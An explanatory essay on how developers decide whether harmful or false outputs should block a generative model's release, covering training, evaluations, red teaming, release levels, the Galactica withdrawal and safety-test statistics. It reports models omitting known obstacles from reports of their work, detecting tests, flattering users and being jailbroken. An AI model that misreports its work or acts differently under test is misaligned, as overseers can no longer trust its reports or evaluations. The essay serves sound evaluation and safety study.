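# When harmful or false outputs should block the release of a generative model

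## What is being decided when a generative model is released?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to an input, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney run on generative models. Releasing a model means giving people outside the organisation that built it some way to use it. Developers test their models before release, and the tests turn up unwanted outputs such as working malware, cruel advice and invented facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. According to the report, current techniques lower the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

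A developer who waited for a faultless model would never release one, so the developer has to decide which faults are launch-blocking, meaning bad enough on their own to stop a release until someone fixes them. Many of the faults to consider are harmful outputs: text, images, audio or code that can injure, deceive or wrong someone, whether or not the user asked for them.

### How unwanted outputs arise

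Developers train a generative model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units in which a number called a "weight" sets the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, the network predicts parts of a vast body of existing material, which for a language model usually means the next fragment of a text. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Over many repetitions, the network comes to encode patterns of grammar, style and fact.

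This first stage causes many of the harmful and false outputs. The training material includes scams, insults and errors, and the network learns to produce likely continuations, whether or not they are true or kind. When asked for a reference on an obscure subject, it may invent a plausible author, journal and year because references in the training material follow that pattern.

A second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this. OpenAI first tunes the model on ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals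 cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, user approval, and adherence to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that choosing the right set of signals is difficult.

A reward signal can also reinforce a habit that nobody meant to reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal for that personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. The signal applied only when the personality was on, but the habit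 grew at nearly the same relative pace when it was off. OpenAI attributes this spread to a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and answers like these went back into the data for further tuning. A later model, GPT-5.5, began training before anyone had found the cause, and it had the habit too.

The goblin references were harmless, but the same mechanism could produce harmful behavior. OpenAI took months to trace the fault, even though a simple word count could reveal it. Flattery and false confidence are harder to detect because no keyword identifies them.

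### Four kinds of output

The outputs at issue fall into four groups, which differ in what the user asked for and how a tester can find them.

Some outputs are harmful because a user requested them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) mentions the malicious code that people obtained from early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and apps that make intimate images of people without their consent. This is misuse when the user intends the harm. Misuse often takes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. Testers have a fairly clear job with misuse because they know roughly what a criminal would ask for.

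Other outputs cause harm that the user never requested. For example, someone furious with a friend might ask for help with a reply and get an answer that stokes the anger. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 over similar behaviour. This is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. To find such outputs, testers have to imagine which ordinary conversations might go wrong, and there are too many to anticipate them all.

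A model can also produce hallucinations, false statements that it presents as fact, such as a citation of a court case that never took place. Finding them requires a person who knows the right answer or a reference work that contains it.

False reports by a model about its own actions have become a more pressing problem now that models carry out long tasks as agents. A model asked to fix a program may report success without mentioning that one test still fails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regularly reviews system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Because a report of this kind can read perfectly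 well, the only way to detect the problem is to compare the report with the record of what the model did.

The groups overlap. A wrong drug dose is a hallucination, and it is also an unrequested harm if somebody takes it. Separating the groups is still useful because a good result in one is poor evidence about another. A model that refuses every request for malware may still invent citations often.

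### The checks before a release

OpenAI's account of May 2025 is unusually specific about what happens between the end of training and a launch.

Offline evaluations are sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, which the company treats as a proxy for usefulness. Because successive models can answer the same prompts, these tests catch regressions, where a new model does worse than the previous one, but only on problems that someone has written a prompt for.

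Experienced staff also spend a good deal of time talking with the new model, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". A person can notice oddities of tone or judgement that are lost in an average score. But it is then difficult to weigh a tester's sense that something is off against good test scores.

OpenAI uses safety evaluations to check whether a model meets its safety bar, and in May 2025 these were the tests that could block a launch. Most of them covered direct harm by a malicious user, though the company also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. The blocking tests therefore covered harm that a user requests most thoroughly and everything else thinly, and OpenAI committed to closing this gap after the GPT-4o update. For its most advanced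 models, the company also checks, under separate rules, whether a release could enable severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model behave badly. OpenAI uses it for its most advanced models and for risky new product features. OpenAI states in a company report in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before its launch. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages and had access to successive versions for several months. A red team can find a failure that nobody had thought of, but it is much worse at estimating how often that failure will occur, because a failure produced after three days of determined effort is weak evidence of what ordinary users will encounter.

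In a small A/B test, some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and OpenAI compares how they rate answers, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the model. This is the only check that involves ordinary users pursuing their own purposes. But it measures approval, so an answer that pleases users while harming them counts as a success.

The list has grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on users under 18, jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, mental-health conversations with simulated users, hallucinations in cases that users had flagged, and deception about coding work. Even with more tests, results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a weakness that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Models also now distinguish tests from real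 use more often. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

### Degrees of release

Once it has the results, a developer has more options than releasing the model or withholding it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these options into six levels, drawing on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. The levels differ in who can use the model and in what the developer can still do about faults discovered later.

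| Level of access | Example at its original release | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Everything, including whether to release at all |
| Gradual or staged | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | The timing and content of later stages |
| Hosted on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT | The model, its filters, the interface, who has access |
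| Through a programming interface (API) | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, except for the products that customers build on top; it can also limit each customer's volume of use |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Future versions and licence terms, but no copy already downloaded |
| Fully open, with training data and code | BLOOM, GPT-J | The same as for a downloadable model |

A developer's control over a model drops sharply once people can download its weights, a kind of release usually called "open weights". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that before this point, the developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can modify the model, run it privately and pass it on. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia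 AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A host can push a correction to every user at once, while a correction to open weights reaches only those who choose to install it. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even on common and harmless data.

Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set more cautious triggers before release. This is hard to dispute for harms that only a filter or a monitoring team was preventing, because a fault that might last a week on a hosted service can last indefinitely in downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues also stress the benefits of openness, including the chance for outsiders to audit a model and check its developer's claims. Not everyone who can download a model can run it, however. Solaiman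 and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of processors.

Staged release is supposed to allow time for learning between steps, and that time has varied widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) counts 264 days from the announcement of GPT-2 to the publication of its largest weights. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, offered hosted access from the start, and published the weights eleven days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had no interval. Eleven days of public use can expose a conspicuous fault; in 2022, Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days. But eleven days is a short time for studying effects on society, which Solaiman estimates generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. A schedule also holds only as long as the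 weights stay secret. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after its hosted release began.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent case at the closed end. OpenAI cancelled its planned October 2026 release, as Jackson (2026) recounts in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. A model without a public release may still be in use. OpenAI's November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a stage between research and external release, with its own testing and monitoring.

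### The model and the product around it

People who open ChatGPT are using a model inside a product. The model is the trained network. The product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, an interface, and rules about who may have an account. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) divides safeguards in much the same way. Developers train some into the model, for instance by tuning it on examples of refusal. Others operate outside the model, such as content filters and classifiers that detect troubling use. The report also lists user verification, tiers of access and staged deployment among these outer safeguards. An age check belongs in the same group.

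A developer can often fix an output by changing either the model's prompt or its training, but changing the prompt is much faster. When OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool, they added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to leave them out. For a lasting fix, OpenAI removed the reward signal behind the goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, but these changes could help only models that had yet to be trained. The prompt instruction was quick to add but easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the creatures back.

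Filters also have drawbacks. Solaiman notes that Stable Diffusion's filter mainly blocked sexually explicit images and let violence and gore through, which amounts to a judgement about which of them is unsafe. Solaiman adds that blocking sensitive topics can exclude whole identity groups. Filters can also mislead evaluators. Solaiman and colleagues observe that an interface may hide the layers on top of a model and so distort the picture of how the model itself performs. A test of the complete product can therefore find no harmful output even though the underlying model still produces it. That result may be good enough for a hosted service whose filters work, but it offers little reassurance when the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

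For each bad output found in testing, the developer has three questions to answer. The first is how serious the output is, given the damage it could do and how often it will occur. The second is whether the failure is the developer's or that of a user who worked to obtain the output. The third is what to weigh the output against, such as the good the model would do, the drawbacks of delaying its release, or the harm people can already do with existing tools.

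## Why was Galactica withdrawn, and what did the dispute settle?

On November 15, 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Users posted examples of its false and offensive outputs, and Meta took the demo down on November 17. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30 and kept it online, although it also generated false information.

### What Meta promised and what its researchers had measured

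Galactica was built by Papers with Code, a small team that Meta had acquired in 2019. The team ran a website matching machine-learning papers to their code. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report training the model on 106 billion tokens (short fragments of text), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. They wanted to relieve information overload, and argued that a search engine only points to documents, whereas a model trained on the literature could write the review article or encyclopaedia entry itself. They expected language models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

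The launch post, reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, promised that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, "generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that if people typed in a text, Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". His post became the evidence critics cited most often, and the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes it in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes*.

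Taylor and colleagues had already tested several of the abilities in question. The table gives results for their largest model.

| Test | Galactica | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning concept | 51.9% correct | 30.9% (search tool) |
| Do the same for concepts from other sciences | 69.1% correct | 17.3% (search tool) |
| Supply the citation that an author used at a given point in a paper | 36.6% correct | 8.2% (search tool) |
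| Pick the true answer on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law and other subjects | 26% correct | 21% (Meta's OPT) |
| Prefer the more stereotyped of two sentences (50% would mean no bias) | 60.5% | 67.2% (a version of GPT-3) |

These are good research results, since Galactica beat every rival in the table, but they are poor support for a promise of "relevant references". When the model had to fill in a citation, it failed to match the author's choice almost two times in three. Some of those misses will have been real papers that the author could also have cited, so the figure overstates how often the model invented a reference. Taylor and colleagues themselves called the TruthfulQA performance "still low". They also wrote that a layer for verifying outputs was critical before using language models in production, and left that layer to future work.

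Galactica's developers had reason to be optimistic about offensive text. They took 5,000 sentence openings, had the model continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier. Galactica's continuations were toxic much less often than those of the other models. But each continuation was only 20 tokens long, and an average over short continuations is a poor guide to what a model will write when someone asks for a whole article praising something vile.

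### Three days online

People who tried Galactica found errors and fabrications in its output. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits David Chapman with perhaps the first warning, about an article Galactica had written on bears in space. *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted by Gelman, reported that the model made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors. Marcus had it write an encyclopaedia entry about him and judged 85% of it false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Snoswell and Burgess, two researchers writing in The Conversation, asked it to explain ideas from their own fields. The answers used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms.

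Some of Galactica's output was offensive as well as wrong. AI Weirdness, a blog about odd machine behaviour, mentions "profoundly racist content". The team had installed a filter that blocked certain words, but Ross Taylor, the lead author, recalled in 2024 that the filter caused its own backlash because it also blocked words that are harmless in many contexts (transcript in Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*). Snoswell and Burgess relay both complaints, that Galactica produced hate speech and that it refused politically tinged queries.

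Accounts of the withdrawal differ. In its statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused" the demo. LeCun replied in a comment on Gelman's post that the team members took the demo down themselves because the reaction had distressed them so much, and that neither management nor the press office had made the decision. A year later Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat for *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had acted to make sure "people were not misled into using it". Taylor told Lambert in 2024 that there was more to the story, that he wasn't sure he could discuss it, and that the true reasons would astonish people.

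None of these accounts mentions a test or error-rate limit that Galactica had failed to meet, so the withdrawal is hard to treat as a precedent for how much falsehood should block a release. It looks more like a small team gave in to public anger, perhaps along with other reasons that outsiders don't know about.

Meta also left the model's weights available for anyone to download, and AI Weirdness ran experiments on a copy hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Removing the demo protected casual visitors who might have believed its answers, but it did very little to stop someone who wanted to mass-produce fraudulent papers, because that person could still run a copy.

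### The case that fluent falsehood is dangerous

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gave the fullest version of this argument, which The Decoder reports. He argued that Galactica writes grammatical text that feels real, and that some of it would end up in scientific submissions, where reviewers would struggle to spot the errors. Other authors would then cite that work, and even papers that don't exist, so the errors would spread and influence how people think. Black concluded that the model was useless for scientific work and dangerous. He didn't think a warning about hallucinations was enough, because nobody could "stuff the text back in" once it was out.

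Marcus stressed quantity. He thought Galactica was dangerous because it mixed truth and falsehood "plausibly & at scale", a phrase that appears in VentureBeat's *What Meta's Galactica missteps mean for GPT-4*. Readers treat clumsy writing as a sign of bad content, and a fluent model removes that sign and makes the text almost free to produce. Marcus predicted a "tipping point" in the flow of misinformation if nobody stopped the model.

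Black seems right about warnings, because a disclaimer on the website isn't included when a user copies a paragraph into a manuscript. His claim about detection holds better for some errors than others. An invented reference can be found in a minute if someone checks it, but a muddled account of an algorithm can get past anyone who isn't a specialist. Both men's arguments also depended on the assumption that many users would pass the text on unchecked. That was a reasonable guess, but neither had evidence for it yet. Fake papers already existed, as Snoswell and Burgess point out, so the damage to worry about was whatever Galactica would add to that problem.

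### LeCun's defence

LeCun made two separate arguments, and they deserve separate treatment.

LeCun argued that the critics were using the tool wrongly. He wrote under Gelman's post that Galactica was a "super predictive keyboard", a research project that would suggest a scientist's next sentence, reference or formula. Elsewhere he said it was like a driving assistant, which leaves the driver in charge. But critics had asked it about the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass, and then announced that it would destroy society. LeCun compared their reaction to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

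This purpose predated the dispute. Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build Galactica in as a writing aid. The comparison with a knife has some force for the antisemitism prompt, where the user asks for something vile and gets it. Gelman wasn't convinced even there. He pointed out that LeCun had said the demo existed so that people could find weaknesses, which these people had done, and that other users might want antisemitic articles in bulk.

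The comparison fails for the rest of the complaints. Snoswell and Burgess wanted a technical idea explained, and Marcus wanted an encyclopaedia entry, both uses that Meta had advertised. When LeCun complained about such quick trials, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the home page invited visitors to submit a title for a wiki article. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, a newsletter essay, treats this reply as the main lesson of the episode. The comparison also fails for the prompt about bears in space. The prompt was a joke, but it used an advertised function and exposed the fault that ruined the serious answers too, which was that the model would write confidently about anything, real or not. Nobody is likely to believe in the bears, but readers could believe a wrong account of an unfamiliar protein.

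LeCun also argued that people had been predicting mass misuse of language models for years, and it largely hadn't happened. The Decoder similarly observed at the time that models of comparable power were already available for download, and no flood of machine-written fake news had appeared.

Absence of harm is evidence of safety only if the harm would probably have shown up by then. Galactica was public for three days, but Black feared a slow contamination of the literature, and a paper takes months to write, submit, review and publish. Even if a dangerous model had a one in fifty chance of causing a documented case in its first three days, and a harmless model had none, three days without a case would be 98% as likely with the dangerous model as with the harmless one. The lack of documented cases in those three days is therefore very weak evidence that Galactica was safe.

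The record of earlier models is better evidence because it covered years, but it has two weaknesses. First, The Decoder notes that OpenAI had released GPT-3 in stages and used various methods to limit misuse, so the kind of caution that Meta skipped may partly explain the lack of deliberate fake news. Second, that lack is weak evidence about whether honest scientists and students would pick up errors from a tool that Meta had recommended to them.

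### The model or the claims made for it

The Algorithmic Bridge argues that a model that writes plausible scientific text is an interesting achievement, and that the trouble began when Galactica's makers claimed it could reason and write papers. Pineau partly agreed, telling VentureBeat that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research was too big, and that Meta "probably misjudged" those expectations. She also called the launch low-key, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's post.

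One way to test this view is to imagine the same model described accurately. Galactica would have done much less damage if it had been offered inside Overleaf as a tool that suggests citations and is often wrong, because users could have checked each suggestion and would have known they had to. Snoswell and Burgess concede that it might have worked as a "fancy autocomplete" for people who already knew their subject. They also explain that the advertised use could not have worked at that level of accuracy, because an explanation that only an expert can check is no use to the people who need one.

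Meta disclosed in the notes accompanying the model that it was "often prone to hallucination", and the demo carried four disclaimers to that effect. But the company was telling users both to have the model write an encyclopaedia article and not to trust the result. Those instructions are hard to follow together, and the invitation was more prominent than the warning.

But better marketing would not have fixed the faults in how the team set up the product. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, Taylor wrote that his team of eight was overstretched, "lost situational awareness", and released a base model without checks. A base model has had no post-training, so it has not been trained to decline requests. Taylor also told Lambert that the team had raised the demo's temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. This made the prose read better but the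 citations less accurate, so the published citation scores probably overstate the citation accuracy of the version the public used.

### Andrew Ng's middle position

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, praised the research and asked people to stop abusing the researchers. He saw exciting uses for Galactica but also a risk of large-scale fakery. Nobody had a sound way to weigh the uses against the risk, and informed people disagreed widely, so Ng concluded that Meta should have assessed the model more thoroughly before opening the demo. He suggested that Meta could have run limited-access trials to test whether the model was useful to outsiders and to look for ways to reduce the harm.

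Taylor, a Galactica author, says he wanted the public demo to serve as a trial that would show what scientists would ask. By his own account it went badly, because journalists flooded the demo with questions from outside its domain. A few hundred invited scientists would have given him better data and far fewer screenshots of bad outputs, so on this point his experience supports Ng.

Ng doesn't discuss the time a limited trial would take, and OpenAI's launch was two weeks away. Taylor told Lambert that his team wanted to be first and saw an early demo as a fast way to gather prompts and catch up with OpenAI, which had far more people working on language models. Ng also doesn't say what a trial would have to find before Meta could go ahead. Black, Marcus and LeCun gave no figure either, so all four could have read the same trial report and disagreed just as much.

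### Why ChatGPT stayed online

ChatGPT soon proved to have the same weakness, which OpenAI admitted in its announcement. VentureBeat reported that the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Pineau maintains that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores give her some support, although they compare Galactica with older models, not ChatGPT. If she is right, the rate of false statements can't explain why Galactica was withdrawn and ChatGPT wasn't. Several other differences might explain it, but they wouldn't necessarily justify it.

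OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a chatbot, while Meta presented Galactica as a generator of papers and encyclopaedia entries. Taylor thinks the chat format was a big part of ChatGPT's success. The format also has some bearing on harm, because a reader can question a chatbot's answer on the spot. An article with headings and references looks finished, which encourages people to copy it. This difference favours OpenAI only somewhat, because people can copy a chatbot's answers too.

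OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback, and it refused many offensive requests that Galactica would have fulfilled. The refusals didn't always work, and early users obtained malicious code, but they still justify treating the two models differently over racist text. They don't help someone who asks an innocent question and gets an invented reference. Taylor doubts that either a better model or training on human feedback would have saved Galactica.

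ChatGPT could help with far more tasks than Galactica, and a greater benefit can justify accepting more errors. Its popularity came after the launch, so it can't have justified the decision to launch, and a larger audience also means that more people read each kind of mistake.

**Reputation.** Taylor believes the language-model boom was never going to start at a big technology company, and that memories of the 2016 US election counted against Meta. Ng thought so too, and pointed out that Stability AI had released the image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. He didn't find the double standard unfair, because a company's record matters and a large company can push a product on more people. Those are good reasons to demand more testing from Meta, but not to think that a false citation from Meta misleads a reader more than one from OpenAI.

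Critics could have put more emphasis on another difference between Galactica and ChatGPT. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights on its own servers, so it could correct the model after launch. Meta gave up that control by releasing Galactica's weights on the first day. This is the best argument for having been stricter with Galactica, and it applies to the release of the weights, which Meta left available.

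Black and Marcus had objected most strongly to Galactica's tendency to state falsehoods with confidence. ChatGPT's success showed that, in practice, this flaw would not by itself keep a model off the market. The affair also changed how Meta released its models. Pineau said the company had learned to publish a guide to responsible use with them. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. Asked why, LeCun said that people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta the last time it made a model available to everyone. A week after the release, somebody posted a link to Llama's weights on the message board 4chan.

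## How are harmful outputs measured before a release?

Developers can't read everything a model will write, so they test a sample. They write a policy that defines harmful output, collect prompts, run the model on them, and have a person or another model grade each response against the policy. The main result is usually a safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the response breaks no safety policy. This rate depends on the policy, the prompts and the grader, so a score of 97% means little to a reader who doesn't know what they were.

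### The policy

OpenAI starts from its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

A value such as care is hard to grade directly because two graders may both endorse it and still disagree about whether a blunt reply to a grieving user is caring. OpenAI therefore grades responses against narrower safety policies. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, these policies turn the Model Spec's principles into stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the model. A romantic role-play that is acceptable for an adult user can therefore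 fail for a fifteen-year-old.

A perfect score shows only that the responses stayed within the policy. The sycophantic GPT-4o update passed launch tests that didn't measure flattery.

### The prompts

OpenAI's main test set for harmful outputs is its Production Benchmarks, a collection of conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. OpenAI introduced it because models were scoring so close to the maximum on an older set that their results no longer distinguished between them. It built the new set around cases its existing models handled badly, and runs it on the model alone, without ChatGPT's filters.

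GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported safe completion rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 99.7% for non-violent illicit behaviour and 95.9% for violent illicit behaviour.

These rates don't describe everyday use, because most people never have a conversation like the ones in the set. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published a mental health score of 27.3% for the August version of GPT-5, which means the model mishandled almost three-quarters of the hard cases OpenAI had assembled for the set.

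Hard cases can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a model gives a bad answer one time in ten, at random, whatever the prompt. A developer builds a test from 500 prompts that produced bad answers. A new model that is no better will pass about 90% of the test, although the old model originally failed every prompt. Running both models on the finished test, as OpenAI does, removes this effect. But the prompts still target the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have different ones that the test doesn't cover.

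The October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the mental-health score on the hard set from 27.3% to 92.6%, a 90% cut in failures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes work with more than 170 mental-health experts, estimates that responses falling short of the desired behaviour declined more broadly by 65–80%, which is still a big improvement but smaller than the hard cases suggest.

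Some test sets contain invented conversations instead. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic prompts, the voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.84 on mental health and 0.97 on illicit behaviour, while the older voice mode scored 0.57 and 0.63. OpenAI warns that results on synthetic prompts can differ from results on prompts based on real use, because the two sets test for different risks. A good result on one set can't replace a good result on the other, because invented prompts can cover a danger that no user has raised yet, while real ones capture the odd ways people actually ask for things.

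### The grader

Human graders are slow, and even experts disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged the same responses agreed 71–77% of the time. For large test sets, developers mostly give a language model the policy and the response and ask it for a verdict.

When harmful outputs are rare, even an accurate grader can give a badly wrong rate. For example, if 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a harmful response, a grader might catch 90 of them but also wrongly flag 2% of the 9,900 harmless conversations, or 198. The measured rate would be 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

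A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the developer believed the rate was 2.5%, the same formula would give about 0.4%. To learn the error rates, people have to grade a sample of the same kind of conversation by hand. The sample has to include many conversations that the grader passed, because any harm it missed is in those.

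Comparisons between two models are more reliable than absolute rates because the same errors affect both. They become less reliable if the new model writes in a style that the grader scores more highly. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. Mistakes in running the test can also distort scores. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs.

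### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model answers 3,000 prompts without a single harmful output, and the prompts are an independent, random sample of the conversations it will have after release. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

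If a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of prompts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a shortcut called the "rule of three". After 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.1%, and at that rate a billion conversations would contain a million failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 answers aren't enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean answers.

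The prompts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the test contains only 100 separate trials and the upper bound is about 3%.

Sampling error also makes regressions harder to detect. On prompts that combine text and images, Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hate, and OpenAI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. Chance could plausibly explain the drop, but the drop may still be real. If a developer gave each of two models its own 400 prompts, a rise in failures from 2% to 4% wouldn't reach the usual threshold for significance, even though twice as many users would be exposed to harm. For serious harms, someone deciding on a release should ask how large a regression the test could have detected.

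### Danger that emerges over a conversation

Tests that use single prompts miss some of the worst cases. A user might describe being humiliated at work, then ask several messages later when the office is busiest. Neither message is alarming alone. OpenAI has sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger typically becomes clear only from the whole exchange. It runs them on the model alone and again with "safety context", a safeguard that brings together warning signs from different conversations. Astra improved significantly on every set. Comparing the two runs shows a decision-maker how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the safeguard.

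OpenAI uses simulated users to test models on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, because a fixed script can't show how a model's replies change the conversation. The simulated users respond to each reply and push the model towards a bad answer. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. The simulations can expose a model that starts well but gradually gives worse answers under continued pressure, though a simulated user may not behave much like a person in distress.

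The score in these simulations is the share of the model's messages that break no policy, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 98% of messages are safe and failures are independent, only about 67% of conversations with 20 replies would have no violations (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). One bad reply to a suicidal user may matter more than 19 good ones, so the share of conversations with any violation would be a better basis for the release decision.

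Tests for users under 18 cover six subjects: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, gore, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the scores apply to users whom ChatGPT has recognised as minors, not to minors it mistakes for adults.

Such a result can quickly go out of date. In September 2026, GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna on five of the six subjects and slightly lower on self-harm. OpenAI tested an updated version in October. It scored 0.734 on teenagers' emotional reliance, compared with 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026)). Although failures on these hard cases had risen from about 7% to about 27%, OpenAI still began giving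 the updated model to ChatGPT's free users on October 8.

On the same day, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens had failed in five key areas of the group's tests, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The group had presumably tested earlier models, so its verdict is weak evidence about the new Luna. It is better evidence that outsiders with a different policy and different prompts can judge a model much more harshly than its developer does.

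### Resistance to jailbreaks

Jailbreak tests measure how often an attacker gets real help from a model. The simplest tests use a fixed set of hostile prompts. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, then counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
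|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 73.8% (69.1–77.9) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 73.0% (68.3–77.2) |
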